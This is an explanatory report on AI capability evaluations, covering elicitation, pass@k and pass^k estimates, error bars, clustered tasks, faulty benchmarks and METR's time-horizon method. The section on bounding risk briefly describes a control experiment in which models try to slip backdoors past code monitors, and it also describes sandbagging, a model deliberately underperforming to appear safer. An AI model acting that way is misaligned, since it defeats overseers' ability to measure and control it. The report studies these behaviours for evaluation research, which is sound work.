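# How test procedure shapes the findings of AI capability evaluations, and why measured capability differs from usable capability

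## What a capability test measures and what it is asked to show

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence system can do, such as write working software, answer graduate-level science questions or break into a computer network. Most of the systems tested are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and power chatbots and coding assistants. Developers test their models before release, and government institutes and outside auditors test them too. A company may use the results to choose a supplier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, have published safety plans in which results on dangerous tasks help determine whether a model needs tighter security or should be withheld from release.

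The result of a capability test depends on the tasks chosen, the number of tries allowed, the tools provided, and how hard the testers work to get the model's best performance. Changing these choices can give a very different result from the same model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an early case. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for computer security, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. When Project Naptime ran the same model inside different software, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

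### The parts of a test

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with its own inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at the task, and a grader as the logic that scores the attempt. The grader should check the outcome, which can differ from what the model reports. For example, a flight-booking agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

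Many of the systems tested are agents, which use tools such as a web browser over many steps. An agent needs a harness, or scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context and runs it in a loop. As Anthropic stresses, an agent's score therefore reflects the harness and the model together. An evaluation harness is the separate system that hands out tasks and collects scores. In this report, "harness" alone means the software around the model. Evaluators also set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may process and write in one attempt, counted in word fragments called tokens.

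Scoring depends on a verifier, which is anything that can distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one, such as a test suite, a person or another model. An evaluation includes a verifier, but people using the model outside the evaluation have to supply their own, and often they have none.

### Four quantities under one name

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations (2025)* distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it). A test measures only performance. This distinction is still too coarse for most decisions, because people usually want to know what a particular user could get the model to do.

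Measured capability is the performance recorded under one stated test procedure. In a hypothetical test, an evaluator gives a model that transcribes old handwriting 100 pages of a great-grandmother's letters. The model sees each page once, as a plain photograph, and transcribes 62 correctly. Its measured capability under this procedure is 62 correct pages out of 100.

A family historian does better, getting 80 pages. She builds a harness that enlarges each line, has the model transcribe every page three times, and uses her own knowledge of the script to pick the best version. Her result shows extractable capability, which is what a specified actor can obtain from a model with specified methods, access and budget. Extractable capability would be lower for an actor with less patience or no knowledge of the script.

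Her nephew uses the company's phone app, which shrinks photographs before the model receives them. The app's safeguards (the refusal training, classifiers, access limits and account checks that restrict what a deployed model will do) also block several pages about an illness. He gets 45 correct pages, but he cannot read the script, so he does not know which ones are correct. He can safely use only the short, clearly written pages, perhaps 30 of them, on which the app hardly ever fails. Those pages represent the deployable capability, which is what users can reliably obtain from the system as the company offers it.

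Total capability is whatever any procedure could draw out of the model. Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) with a national archive's holdings might bring the count to 95, and so might a prompt that nobody has thought of yet. Total capability can't be measured directly because nobody can run every procedure. The concept is also imprecise, since enough further training would teach the model to read the letters rather than show whether it already could.

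Elicitation is all the work done after training to draw out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning. The historian's enlarging, repeating and choosing are examples. An elicitation gap is the difference between what a test found and what better elicitation would have found, which in the historian's case is at least 18 pages.

### A score is an estimate of an average

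If the evaluator ran the same 100 pages again the next day, she might count 59 correct, or 66. Language models normally pick their words partly at random. Setting that randomness to zero does not fully remove the variation, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models (2026)*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Even then, the way a provider batches requests on its servers can change an answer.

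Each task i therefore has its own probability, pᵢ, that the system solves it in one attempt under the given procedure. The evaluator wants the average of these probabilities across all n tasks, (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n, which is called pass@1. She estimates it with the share of attempts that succeeded.

The meaning of an average score depends on which tasks it covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the success rate on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, the success rate across the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often report a single percentage without specifying which they mean. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions of the same sort. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly will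 probably do about as well on more questions from that set, Barnett and Thiergart note, but real attacks do not come from the set.

An average also doesn't show how success is spread. NIST reports that a group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two task sets, one of word problems about small tables and one of logical arguments to judge valid or invalid. The models' results on the table problems were more consistent when a question was repeated, but varied more between questions, than their results on the logic problems.

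In an extreme case, a steady model always solves the same 83 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 17, while an erratic model solves each of the 100 on 83% of attempts. Both score 83% on average. Users of the steady model soon learn which tasks to give it. Users of the erratic model can't rely on any single answer, but those who can retry and recognise success will eventually get all 100 tasks solved. Evaluators can measure this difference with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed.

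### Hazard and usefulness

Which of these figures an evaluator should report depends on the purpose of the test. Some tests assess whether a model could help someone do serious harm, while others assess whether it would do a particular job for a user. The International Network's guide puts the choice of purpose first because it affects the choice of benchmark, the scoring and the reporting.

An evaluator assessing hazard needs an upper bound on what someone could obtain, while one assessing usefulness needs the typical result under conditions like those of the real work. The guide therefore suggests mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk. It adds that elicitation should bring out the level of performance relevant to the test's purpose, which need not be the maximum.

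A procedure that is right for one purpose can badly mislead on the other. Suppose an agent breaks into a certain kind of server on one attempt in twenty, each attempt costs $5, and the attacker can see at once whether it worked. If the attempts are independent, an attacker needs twenty on average, or $100, so reporting only the 5% success rate could make the threat seem smaller than it is. Suppose a shop is considering an agent for handling refunds that also succeeds one time in twenty. Its pass@100, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts, is above 99%. The shop still shouldn't buy it, because each customer's refund gets only one attempt, and nobody is available to pick out a successful attempt from many.

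Refusals also mean different things in usefulness and hazard tests. A refusal gives the user nothing, so a usefulness test should count it as a failure. In a hazard test, the same refusal may hide a capability that a determined person could use by getting around the safeguards. Hazard evaluators therefore often test a helpful-only model, a version that the developer trained to comply with requests but gave no refusal training. Its scores would overstate how well the public product performs on any task that the product tends to refuse.

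Some evaluators report a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A time horizon at a 50% success rate is of limited use to a buyer who needs the work done correctly 99 times in 100.

For many hazards, the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. A model can score well on a test of dangerous knowledge but give little uplift if a search engine already supplies the same facts.

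Showing that a model poses a hazard takes different evidence from showing that it does not. In a call for research proposals, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked for tests that could "rule in" risks, meaning that a strong performance would be compelling evidence that the model could cause serious harm. The tasks in such tests have to be about as hard as causing the harm in practice. Easier tasks can help rule a risk out, since a model that fails them will presumably fail harder ones, but success on them is weak evidence that a model could cause a catastrophe.

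### From a test to a bound on risk

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by Clymer for the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation by its purpose of assessing hazards. The evaluation produces a number that particular models will not exceed on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. Clymer splits the work into four steps, and his example is an experiment on models that write code and might insert backdoors, which are hidden ways into the software.

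1. Specify a risk metric. Here it is proportional to the number of backdoors that a model inserts over the whole deployment.
2. Construct a proxy task, a test task that stands in for the real activity of concern. The researchers set programming problems in which the model tries to insert a backdoor while monitors watch its code.
3. Elicit capabilities. A red team, people who play the adversary, prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks.
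4. Extrapolate. The researchers use statistics and game theory to get from the test results to a conservative estimate for the real deployment.

The third step measures the model's best performance. The steps before and after it are arguments, and a weak one can invalidate the conclusion even if the test is run flawlessly. For example, if the real deployment gives the model ten times as many opportunities as the extrapolation assumed, the number is no longer a bound.

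Elicitation serves two purposes in this scheme. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what a human adversary could achieve by prompting, modifying or building software around the model. Generalization-bounding elicitation does the same for what the model itself might do if something in deployment unlocks dangerous behaviour that did not appear in the test. In both cases, the developer replaces the untrusted party with a "bounding adversary" that is at least as dangerous.

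When the adversaries are human and the deployment stays fixed, a red team can be judged as a stand-in by comparing its labour and skill with theirs. Clymer imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all the likely lone-wolf terrorists and are individually more skilled. If the contractors cannot get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably cannot either. This comparison no longer works once the developer publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, because outsiders can then keep improving the model for years and no red team can stand in for the entire research community. The remedy in the Redwood Research post is to forecast such improvements or to repeat the tests as methods advance. Retesting is useful only if the developer still holds the model on secure servers and can act on the results.

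A model might underperform in a capability test because it is sandbagging (strategically doing badly so as to appear safer), because some aversion to harmful tasks survived its training, or because it imitates how a human would do the task even though it has a better method. To account for this, the developer has to build a version of the model that behaves as badly as the original might in deployment. Whether fine-tuning can reliably produce such a version is an empirical question.

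### Two premises behind "it cannot, so it is safe"

Developers use test results in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, find that many of these arguments rely on two premises. The first is that if a model does not show a capability in the test, it probably cannot cause harm with that capability. The second is that evaluators will see precursors, which are milder, related capabilities, before the dangerous ones arrive.

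Their objection to the no-show premise starts from the fact that a success shows a system can do at least that much, but a failure sets no upper bound on what it can do. A better harness or further training might have turned the failure into a success, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo. This is hardly controversial any more. *What Lies Beyond Perception (2026)* calls it a commonplace and adds that evaluators cannot certify more than the distinctions they are able to draw. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* likewise holds that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

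This argument undermines Clymer's upper bounds less than it seems to. No test can bound a model's total capability, but to assess the risk of human misuse, evaluators only need to bound the capability that the relevant attackers could extract. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle do this if they were consistently better than the attackers at eliciting capability. They doubt that evaluators meet this condition today, especially when the attackers are states. They see no comparable solution for a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester found.

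*Declare and Justify*, a companion paper by Barnett and Thiergart (2024), lists the conditions a test must meet before a model's failure on it can count as evidence of safety. The evaluators must have thought of every relevant route to harm. Success at the proxy task must be necessary for success at the dangerous one; if there is another way to do the damage, a model can fail the proxy and still be dangerous. Elicitation must also have been adequate, which means as good as the attackers' for misuse and close to the model's true limit for autonomous harm. Even a careful argument can fail to establish the link between ability and harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) judged the claim that severe harm requires the stealth of a top human to be "not established".

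The precursor premise depends on all of that being true of the precursor tests, and on the precursor being a real prerequisite for the later capability. A model will plausibly write simple programs before it writes complicated code with a concealed backdoor, but Barnett and Thiergart know of no good method for showing that one capability must come before another. A common cause could produce both at once. Evaluators also have to track everything that makes models more capable, including better data and algorithms, and use it to make accurate forecasts.

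The timing of tests also matters. A developer might test each time it doubles its training compute. If the precursor appears at 1.2 times the compute used at the last test and the dangerous capability appears at 1.8 times, the next test, at 2 times, will find both at once.

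## Choosing the tasks and putting error bars on the score

To find out how well a model fixes software bugs, an evaluator tests it on a few hundred and uses the score to estimate how it would do on the rest. A benchmark is therefore a sample, and as with a poll, the evaluator has to consider whether the sample resembles the population and whether it is big enough.

### Where the tasks come from

Evaluators can't draw software bugs at random from a complete list, the way a pollster draws names from an electoral roll, so they often use whatever tasks they can get. Statisticians call this convenience sampling. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann et al., 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that over a quarter relied on convenience sampling and fewer than one in six used any statistical test to support their comparisons.

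Government testers have the same difficulty. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from several countries tested whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Few public datasets for agents existed, so the testers adapted some questions written for chatbots, changing requests for instructions into orders to carry out the task. This was a sensible way to build a test, but the pass rate on such a collection doesn't measure the pass rate on fraud in general.

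Changing the sample of tasks can change the conclusion. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes estimates of their time horizons. In January 2026, it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to new testing software (METR, 2026). The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time for the best models' horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes these changes mainly to the tasks and to random noise. It thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

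The range of difficulty matters as much as the mix of topics. Suppose one model can complete day-long programming projects and another only hour-long ones. On a test with no task longer than ten minutes, both may score close to 100%. The evaluator learns that their limits lie above ten minutes, and she would learn nothing else by adding a thousand more ten-minute tasks.

### How far the score would move with other tasks

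*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen set. The score then depends partly on luck, because the evaluator may happen to draw easy questions and the model may happen to do well on its attempts.

Suppose she draws N tasks and runs K attempts at each. As before, pᵢ is the probability that the model solves task i in one attempt.

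1. Across the whole population of tasks, pᵢ varies. Call its variance V. This is the variance between tasks.
2. A single attempt at task i is a pass or a fail, with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Averaging K independent attempts reduces this to pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K. Call the population average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) W, so that the average within-task variance of a K-attempt score is W/K.
3. By the law of total variance, the score on one randomly drawn task has variance V + W/K.
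4. Averaging over N independently drawn tasks divides this by N:

variance of the mean score = (V + W/K) / N

The standard error is the square root of this variance. With enough tasks, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score should contain the population average about 95% of the time.

Miller's example has success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average of p is then 1/2 and the average of p² is 1/3, so V = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and W = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The formula gives these standard errors:

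| Tasks | Attempts per task | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 5 | 3.4 |
| 100 | unlimited | 2.9 |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 |

With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, a score of 50% has an interval of roughly 40% to 60%. Repeating the attempts helps at first, but it can't bring the standard error below 2.9 points with only 100 tasks. An evaluator who can run 400 attempts should spread them over 400 tasks, which gives a standard error of 2.5 points, rather than make four attempts at each of 100 tasks, which gives 3.5. Repeats make more sense when new tasks are expensive to write, or when she needs to know which tasks the model solves reliably.

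A common mistake is to count every attempt as a separate task. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while accounting for which attempts belonged to which task gave 7.3 points. The average was 48% in both analyses.

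The larger figure is the right one for what NIST calls generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy concerns only the tasks in the test, so V drops out of the formula and enough attempts can make the error as small as the evaluator likes. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, the standard error in Miller's example would be 1.8 points instead of 3.4. An engineer checking whether a new harness raised the score on a particular benchmark can use the smaller number, but a buyer who wants to know how good the model is at that sort of work needs the larger one. Milletarì and Kundu note that more attempts also can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

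Comparing two models takes a large number of tasks, even when their scores are subtracted task by task. The subtraction removes some of the random variation that comes from the choice of tasks, because tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Miller works through a case in which both models have evenly spread success probabilities with a correlation of 0.5. He concludes that the evaluator needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five, with a 5% rate of false alarms. The example contains an arithmetic slip (the variance of the difference is 1/12, not 1/9), and the corrected figure is about 727. Both figures assume that the evaluator knows each success probability exactly. With one pass-or-fail attempt per question for each model, the same formula gives about 3,600.

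### Tasks that come in families

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, and often they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may get several questions wrong. To account for this, Miller brought clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, to language-model evaluation. The method adds a term for how much scores within the same group rise and fall together. It roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

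A rule from survey sampling gives a quick estimate of how much grouping tasks increases the variance of the score. If each group has m tasks, grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same group. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the rule on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made by varying templates. For a small maths model, ρ was about 0.74. Using ten variants of each of ten templates therefore multiplies the variance by 1 + 9 × 0.74, or about 7.7, so the 100 problems give a score about as precise as 13 independent problems would.

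The measured effect was larger than the rule predicted. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The rule underestimated the increase because the 100-template samples used up much of the available pool, which made their scores vary unusually little. Ordinary 95% intervals stayed the same width, and with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

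Families of tasks aren't always this alike. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, draws on 12 code repositories, but ρ for a typical system was only about 0.03. Even so, forty tasks from two repositories gave only as much information as about 26 tasks drawn at random. Clustered methods can't produce reliable error bars for a sample like that, because two repositories contain little information about how repositories differ. When Qiu built 95% intervals by resampling whole repositories, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. He recommends estimating ρ from other systems' published results before choosing the tasks. Ten earlier submissions were usually enough to plan a test for a typical new one.

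### Small tests

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred tasks. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, a modest shortfall compared with the error that clustering can cause. The intervals are much less reliable for scores near 0% or 100%. A model that answers 20 questions out of 20 gets a standard error of zero, which would imply that it never makes mistakes. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 84% to 100% in this case.

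The UK AI Security Institute has proposed hierarchical models for tests with several layers (attempts within tasks, tasks within families, families within benchmarks). *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software for fitting them. These models use partial pooling, which moves the estimate for a task with few attempts towards the average of similar tasks and leaves the estimate for a well-measured task nearly unchanged. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared them with resampling whole clusters. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much reasoning helps moved a quarter as much as the resampling estimates. However, the evaluator has to specify how the layers vary, and that choice can influence the result when there are few groups.

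Hierarchical models can also show when more tasks won't help. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) split the variation in agent leaderboards into its sources. Overall differences between models had a standard deviation of 0.78 on the fitted scale. Some models also did unusually well on particular tasks (0.88), on particular benchmarks (0.52) or with particular harnesses (0.36). Adding tasks averages out the task effects, but evaluators need more benchmarks and more harnesses to average out the benchmark and harness effects.

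### Faulty tasks

Error bars only cover the luck of the draw. If the test marks correct answers as wrong, every run will repeat the mistake.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which uses automated tests to grade a model's code. The audit covered the 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Because OpenAI selected problems that models were failing, this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but it gives a minimum of about 82 faulty problems out of 500. A model that fixed every bug correctly could therefore lose 16 points. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores.

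OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, are faulty. Tasks written by experts can be faulty too. More than 60 mathematicians helped build FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult maths problems. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest tier now has 43 problems instead of 50. METR removed 15 tasks from its suite in the January update and revised another 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could easily cheat.

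Tasks that reject correct answers do the most harm when a model is close to the top of the scale, because these faulty tasks may account for most of its remaining failures. This error is particularly bad in a hazard test, since evaluators may take those failures as evidence that the model can't do something dangerous.

### METR's time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and its main figure is the horizon at a 50% success rate. METR gets a task's length by timing skilled people and taking the geometric mean of their successful attempts. If it has no such times, a researcher estimates the length. Each model then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and METR fits a curve to the passes and failures. For a task of length t, the predicted probability of success p satisfies

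p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

The left side is the odds of success. For each model, the fit estimates h, the 50% horizon, and β, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model has even odds on an hour-long task, odds of 4 to 1 (80%) on a 15-minute task, and odds of 1 to 4 (20%) on a four-hour task.

METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as four tasks. It repeats the fit on random resamples of families, tasks and attempts to get an interval. This handles clustering sensibly, and the intervals are wide. In the January update, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

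The suite has few tasks of the length at which the best models now reach their limits. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. Only five tasks take 16 hours or longer. In Miller's evenly spread example, five tasks with eight attempts at each give a standard error of 14 points, so if the observed success rate is 50%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 78%. A horizon in this range depends largely on the shape of the curve fitted to the shorter tasks. METR warns on its estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

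In a March 2026 analysis of its own method, METR (2026) showed how far a few tasks or a modelling choice could move the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then about 12 hours:

- Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which this model did especially well.
- Fitting other reasonable curves reduced recent models' horizons by up to 35%.
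- Changing the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes cut its horizon to 9 hours.

In the last result, a better record produced a worse score because the curve allows almost no failures on very easy tasks. When a model fails a few, the fit flattens the whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Failures on long tasks can distort the fit in the other direction. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical forum post, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours. Its 50% horizon was still only 59 minutes because it solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours.

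The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by around 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

METR finds that most reasonable changes stay inside the published intervals. Errors of this size are small compared with the long-run trend, in which the horizon rose from under four minutes for GPT-4 to over five hours for Opus 4.5. But they are too large to support a claim that one leading model has overtaken another because its horizon is 12 hours rather than nine.

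### Should capability be an average at all?

A time horizon is not a robust measure, but it describes how success falls as tasks get harder, which an average leaves out. Voudouris and colleagues argue that every capability measurement should do this. They regard a capability as a disposition, like fragility. A wine glass is fragile because of what would happen if something struck it, and engineers measure fragility by finding the force at which things break. In the same way, a model's arithmetic ability is the relationship between the demands of a problem and the probability of a correct answer.

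To measure a capability, evaluators would specify which system they are testing, including any harness or filters, and propose which features make the tasks hard. They would measure those features independently of how any model performs, then vary them and record how success changes. For arithmetic, the features might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. The result could be the largest number of steps at which the model still usually succeeds.

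An average score combines failures with different causes, so a score of 62.5% on a maths benchmark doesn't show whether the model struggled with long problems or with large numbers. Voudouris and colleagues say that such scores lack construct validity, meaning nobody has shown that the test measures what it is supposed to measure. They make a similar objection to item response theory, a statistical method from psychology that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the same table of results. Difficulty then means only that many models failed the task, and adding another model to the table can change every model's estimated ability.

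Some evidence supports their worry about inferring abilities from scores alone. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant "ability" extracted by standard methods was largely a stand-in for the model's size. He proposed a statistical model that accounts for size separately, and it predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than an existing method. Purely statistical approaches can therefore improve, but better predictions still don't explain what makes the tasks hard.

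An average score is more useful when the benchmark closely resembles the work. A shop that tests a refund agent on a random sample of last month's refund requests needs the average, but doesn't need to know what makes refunds difficult. The average can mislead when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose a model solves 90% of short tasks and 30% of long ones. A benchmark with equal numbers of each gives 60%, but a firm whose work is 80% long tasks will see 42%. The firm could have calculated this itself if the evaluator had reported success by length.

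METR's results also show how hard the alternative is. The time a task takes humans is a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models' scores, as Voudouris and colleagues require, but it is a crude one. Opus 4.6 did far better on one type of long task than its results on other tasks would suggest, so length can't be the only thing that makes tasks hard for it. A proper curve would need several task features and plenty of tasks at every level of each, which takes much more work than a single average. It would still describe the model under only one test procedure, and a better harness could shift the whole curve.

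The greatest promised benefit is predicting performance on tasks that are too dangerous to set. Engineers infer the load that would break a beam from its behaviour under safe loads, and Voudouris and colleagues hope to infer performance on harmful tasks from harmless ones that make the same demands. They acknowledge that finding demands common to both is the main scientific challenge. Even with a single measure of difficulty, reasonable curves for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5 at the edge of METR's suite, so for now an extrapolation beyond the tested tasks is better treated as a hypothesis than as a bound on risk.

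## Choosing how many attempts to make and how to count them

A system that always solves the same half of a benchmark's tasks and one that solves every task half the time both have a pass@1 of 50%. An evaluator who runs each task only once can't tell them apart.

Repeated attempts do tell them apart. If a system solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

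Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k requires all k to succeed. The evaluator calculates each metric for every task, then averages across tasks.

| System | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: half the tasks, every time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic: every task, half the time | 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |

These two systems are the extremes. Any other system with an average of 50% has a pass@5 between 50% and 96.9% and a pass^5 between 3.1% and 50%.

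The right k depends on the use. For attackers who can retry, it is the number of tries they can make. For a firm that sends the same kind of request to an agent 20 times a day and wants a day without errors, the relevant measure is pass^20, the chance that all 20 attempts succeed. For that chance to reach even 50%, the agent needs to succeed about 97% of the time.

### Estimating both figures from the same attempts

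The evaluator doesn't know p, so she runs n attempts at a task and counts c successes. The simplest estimate uses the observed rate, c/n, in place of p in the formulas above. With two successes in ten attempts, this gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.8^5, or 67.2%.

The standard estimate for the same data is 77.8%. Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), and it comes from counting groups of attempts:

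1. Any five of the ten attempts are themselves five independent attempts, so each group of five is a small trial of exactly what pass@5 describes.
2. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten.
3. A group contains no success only if all five come from the eight failures, and there are 56 ways to choose five from eight.
4. The other 196 groups contain at least one success, and 196/252 is 77.8%.

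Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, counted as zero when b is larger than a. The general estimate is then

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The same reasoning gives the estimate for pass^k, which is the share of groups in which every attempt succeeded:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Yao and colleagues (2024) introduced this second measure with τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that deal with customers.

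Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average over many repetitions of the test. Inserting the observed rate gives biased estimates because, as Milletarì and Kundu explain, it amounts to drawing attempts with replacement, so the same attempt can appear in a group several times. Repeated failures make the estimate of pass@k too low, and repeated successes make the estimate of pass^k too high.

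Suppose the true success rate is 20%, so the true pass@5 is 67.2%. If the evaluator repeated her ten-attempt test many times, she would sometimes see no successes and sometimes four or five. Her estimates would average 59.4% if she inserted the observed rate and 67.2% if she counted groups. In the one test where she saw exactly two successes, the observed rate happened to equal the true rate, but she could not have known that.

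An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate when n is small. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, give the example of three successes in five attempts, which produces estimates of 100% for pass@3 and 10% for pass^3. A system with a true success rate of 60% would have values of 93.6% and 21.6%. It is therefore worth running well over k attempts. The formulas don't work when k is larger than n, so the evaluator then has to extrapolate.

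### A unit test is not an attempt

Coding benchmarks usually grade a program with a set of unit tests, each of which checks one piece of behaviour. In the pass@k formula, n is the number of programs sampled for a problem and c is the number that pass all of its tests. Using the number of unit tests as n and the number passed as c produces a figure from a single run, but that figure does not estimate the chance that at least one of k programs is correct.

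*Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when evaluators apply the pass@k formula to unit tests instead of whole attempts. One agent submits a program that passes four of its ten unit tests, and another submits a program that passes two of five. Both programs are wrong, and both pass 40% of their tests, but the formula gives the first agent a pass@5 of 97.6% and the second 100%. The second agent scores higher only because its task had fewer tests.

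The estimator requires n separate tries, each of which could have solved the whole task. Unit tests check parts of a single try, and the program has to pass all of them. In a simulation with three invented agents, Jiang and colleagues found that counting unit tests as separate tries raised scores from 0–12.5% to more than 95%. They also ran a real coding agent once on each of five tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but fully solved only one task.

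### Thinkingbox

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually large set of repeated attempts. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox, published in August 2026, has 507 tasks from five kinds of business, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance policy. An agent talks to a simulated customer, played by another model, and uses tools to change the company's records. It succeeds only if the database ends up with every required change and no others. Eighteen models each made 20 attempts at every task.

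| Model | pass@1 | Solved at least once in 20 attempts | Solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 56.2% | 13.8% |

The ranking depends heavily on the measure. Kimi K3 is first of the 18 models on pass@20, sixth on pass@1 and seventh by the number of tasks it solved on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra is fifth on pass@1, second by the number of tasks it always solved and eleventh on pass@20. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 can't be separated on pass@1, given the error bars, but the number of tasks Opus 5 always solved is nearly twice GPT-5.4's. Claude Opus 4.6 fails two attempts in three, yet the number of tasks it always solved is slightly higher than Kimi K3's.

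Opus 5 is close to the steady system. It always solved 241 tasks, never solved 106, and was inconsistent on 160. Kimi K3 is closer to the erratic one, with 68 always solved, 31 never solved and 408 in between. These breakdowns can't be worked out from the averages. Applying the pass^k formula directly to Kimi K3's average of 57.4% predicts 20 successes in a row about once in 67,000 tries, but Kimi K3 achieved this on more than one task in eight.

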